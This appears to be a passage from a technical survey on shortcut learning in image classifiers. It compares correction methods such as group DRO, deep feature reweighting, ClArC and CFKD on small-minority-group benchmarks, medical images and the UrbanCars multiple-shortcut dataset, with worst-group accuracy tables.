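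Researchers still rely on this benchmark, as Wang and colleagues did for ProME in 2026, but harder tests exist. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* introduced Spurious Vehicles, a dataset of four kinds of vehicle in four settings, such as a highway or a city. Most standard methods failed almost completely on this dataset. The only earlier method that did well used the true outline of every vehicle.

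### Eight exceptions per group

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) removed the advantages that Waterbirds offers. They built datasets of 1,000 pictures, 800 for training and 200 for validation, both with a 98% correlation. Each minority group had eight training pictures and two validation pictures. Only the test sets were large enough to measure the minority groups reliably.

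They used four tasks of this kind:

- In Squares, the label is the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- In Smiling, the label is whether a celebrity smiles, and the shortcut is the opacity of an added watermark.
- In Blond, the label is hair colour, and the shortcut is gender.
- In Camelyon17, the label is whether a tissue sample contains cancer, and the shortcut is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.

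Each task has a symmetric version, with the correlation in both classes, and an asymmetric version, with the correlation in one class and the other class split evenly. A fifth dataset, Follicles, contains 1,507 microscope pictures of ovarian follicles, labeled by stage of maturity. Size is a natural shortcut because more mature follicles are usually larger.

For each dataset, they trained a ResNet-18 from random weights with ERM, then tried to correct it with five methods. Two were group DRO and deep feature reweighting. Two others, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, first estimate the direction in which the shortcut changes the network's features:

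$$v = \frac{\text{Cov}(a, q)}{\text{Var}(q)}$$

Here $a$ is the list of features at some layer, and $q$ is 1 for pictures with the shortcut and 0 for the rest. This is simply the difference between the average features of the two kinds of picture. The calculation uses only one class, so that $v$ doesn't also describe the label. P-ClArC scales $v$ to length 1 and gives every picture the same value along it:

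$$a' = a - \big(v \cdot (a - z)\big)\,v$$

where $z$ is the average for pictures without the shortcut. RR-ClArC leaves the features alone and retrains the network with a penalty on how much its output changes along $v$.

The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses an image generator to change each picture just enough to change the network's answer. A teacher then checks whether the correct label has changed too. If the generator has only faded a watermark, the label should stay the same, so the new picture joins the training set with its original label. Many of these new pictures belong to the minority groups.

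The table gives worst-group test accuracy, using true group labels for all the methods except CFKD, which doesn't need them.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Group DRO | Deep feature reweighting | CFKD | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 50.3% | 4.8% | 88.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 58.8% | 50.0% | 78.0% | 63.0% | 81.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 4.8% | 34.1% | 51.2% | 27.6% | 32.6% |
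| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 42.7% | 1.5% | 84.4% | 14.3% | 65.4% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 39.4% | 35.8% | 52.1% | 38.8% | 55.8% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 43.0% | 41.8% | 67.9% | 55.8% | 66.1% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 53.9% | 23.0% | 45.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 75.6% | 60.5% | 36.2% | 65.3% | 54.9% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
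| Mean | 22.3% | 48.4% | 35.8% | 63.4% | 47.9% | 60.5% |

Group DRO more than doubled the mean, but in four of the nine cases it still misclassified more than half of the worst group. The comparison puts it at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that had finished ordinary training, so that every method started from the same network. Most of these networks already classified all their training pictures correctly. Their losses were close to zero, so the group weights had little effect.

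Deep feature reweighting had the same problem, because it had no held-out pictures and refitted the last layer on 32 training pictures, most of which the network had already memorised. On Follicles it had 372 pictures to refit on, and the network classified only 81.6% of them correctly before the refit. It had the highest worst-group accuracy of all the methods on that dataset, but the test set has only about 150 pictures and four methods tied just behind it.

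CFKD had an advantage over the other methods because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a second network trained on data with equal groups. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so an independent test would be useful. Still, creating new minority examples is a plausible remedy when there are only eight.

### Choosing a model with two pictures

If a validation set has only two pictures from a minority group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A classifier that recognises 40% of the group has a 16% chance of getting both pictures right. If a developer compares 20 such classifiers and their errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one will score 100%, and comparing more classifiers raises that chance.

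Delzer and Bender found that the version of P-ClArC chosen on validation data was not always the one that did best in the test. P-ClArC can be applied at any layer of the network, and on asymmetric Blond, layer 1 was best in validation but layer 6 was best in the test. On Follicles, the chosen version had a mean accuracy of 76.6% over the four groups, while a version that differed in one setting would have reached 81.1%. Group DRO and deep feature reweighting have fewer settings to search, which probably protected them somewhat from this problem.

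The noise can make inaccurate group labels appear to work better than the true ones. Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with group labels estimated with SpRAy, a tool that clusters maps of the image regions a network relies on. On symmetric Smiling, only 20% of the pictures that SpRAy assigned to one of the minority groups belonged there. Yet group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 40.8% with these labels and 4.8% with the true ones.

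### Medical images from several hospitals

Camelyon17 is a realistic version of the hospital shortcut described earlier for pneumonia. Tissue pictures from one hospital are pinker, and those from the other are more purple. If one hospital mainly screens healthy people and the other treats cancer, a network can diagnose cancer from the colour. On the symmetric version, the uncorrected network correctly classified 99% of the validation pictures but only 9.2% of those in the worst test group.

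Group DRO raised that figure to 53.9%, and raised it from 42.1% to 75.6% on the asymmetric version. These are large gains, but a classifier that misses a quarter of any group is hardly ready for diagnosis. The test images also come from the same two hospitals, so the results don't show how the network would perform at a third hospital.

The gain on the asymmetric version depended on knowing which hospital each picture came from. When group DRO used labels inferred by SpRAy instead, its worst-group accuracy was 38.6%, lower than before correction. On the symmetric version, a few pictures from one hospital had a black bar across them, and SpRAy picked out the bar instead of the colour. Hospitals usually record where a picture was taken, so this label should be easy to get.

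Yang and colleagues' comparison includes a much larger example, CXRMultisite, which has 338,134 training X-rays from different sites but only 574 in the smallest group. Worst-group accuracy was 50.1% with ERM, 59.2% with group DRO and 60.8% with deep feature reweighting, again without group labels. Eight of the 17 methods, including ERM, scored between 50.0% and 50.2%, so they may all have failed in the same way.

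### Several shortcuts at once

The black bar was an unplanned second shortcut. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a method corrects only one of several shortcuts. They built UrbanCars, a dataset in which the background and a second object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. For each type of car, the training set has 3,610 pictures in which both match, 190 in which only the background conflicts, 190 in which only the object conflicts, and 10 in which both conflict (*GRIT*, 2025).

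Li and colleagues report how far accuracy falls below its usual level when one or both shortcuts conflict with the car. The table converts these gaps into accuracies. "Usual" accuracy is test accuracy weighted by the training proportions.

| Method | Shortcuts labelled in training | Usual | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
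| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group subsampling | Both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Both | 89.7% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |
| Just Train Twice, one epoch | None | 95.9% | 87.8% | 82.6% | 55.8% |
| Just Train Twice, two epochs | None | 94.6% | 71.3% | 89.3% | 42.5% |

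When group DRO had labels for only the background or only the object, it relied less on the labeled feature but more on the other. Labels for both helped a great deal, but they split the data into eight groups. Group subsampling could then keep only 10 pictures per group, 80 in all, and its usual accuracy fell to 71.1%.

Just Train Twice did no better at handling both shortcuts, because its first network learns them at different times. After one epoch, the network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of the balanced validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The length of the first training run therefore determines which exceptions end up in the error set.

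Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains this pattern with a simple linear model. Suppose a feature agrees with the label with probability $p$, and let its strength be $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. After a method has removed some of the shortcuts, the classifier is right about a group in which the core feature is intact exactly when

$$s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{agree}} s_j - \sum_{\text{conflict}} s_j > 0$$

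where the sums cover the remaining shortcuts. Say the core feature is 90% reliable and each shortcut 95%, which gives strengths of 2.2, 2.9 and 2.9. If only the object conflicts, the background cancels it and the total is 2.2, so the classifier is right. Once a method removes the background, the total falls to −0.7 and the classifier is wrong.

When both shortcuts conflict, the same correction raises the total from −3.7 to −0.7. Alavi proves that, in this model, removing a shortcut can harm individual groups but never lowers worst-group accuracy. This fits the UrbanCars results, where group DRO with background labels lost 17 points when only the object conflicted but gained 11 when both shortcuts did. Partial correction can therefore still be useful, even though it fails some groups, as in Li and colleagues' examples.

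Some methods can handle both shortcuts when the developer knows what they are. Li and colleagues swapped backgrounds and objects between the two types of car, trained a separate last layer for each kind of altered picture, and combined their answers. This reached 90.8% when both shortcuts conflicted. Alavi's method, PEEL, also trains on edited pictures. Given a library of the benchmarks' own edits, it beat methods that use group labels on both UrbanCars and Waterbirds. When software proposed and made the edits, PEEL still beat ERM on five of six benchmarks, but it did less well than with exact edits.

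The evidence that correcting one shortcut strengthens another is weaker in natural photographs. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every test picture cut a ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. In a later test with a retrained last layer, the gain on cartons was 30 points, or 36 when the layer was trained on pictures with altered backgrounds. But ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so the six-point difference amounts to three pictures. *MiMu* (2025) found that a network trained with both a background and a watermark shortcut usually did better than one trained with only the background shortcut, but worse than one trained with only the watermark.
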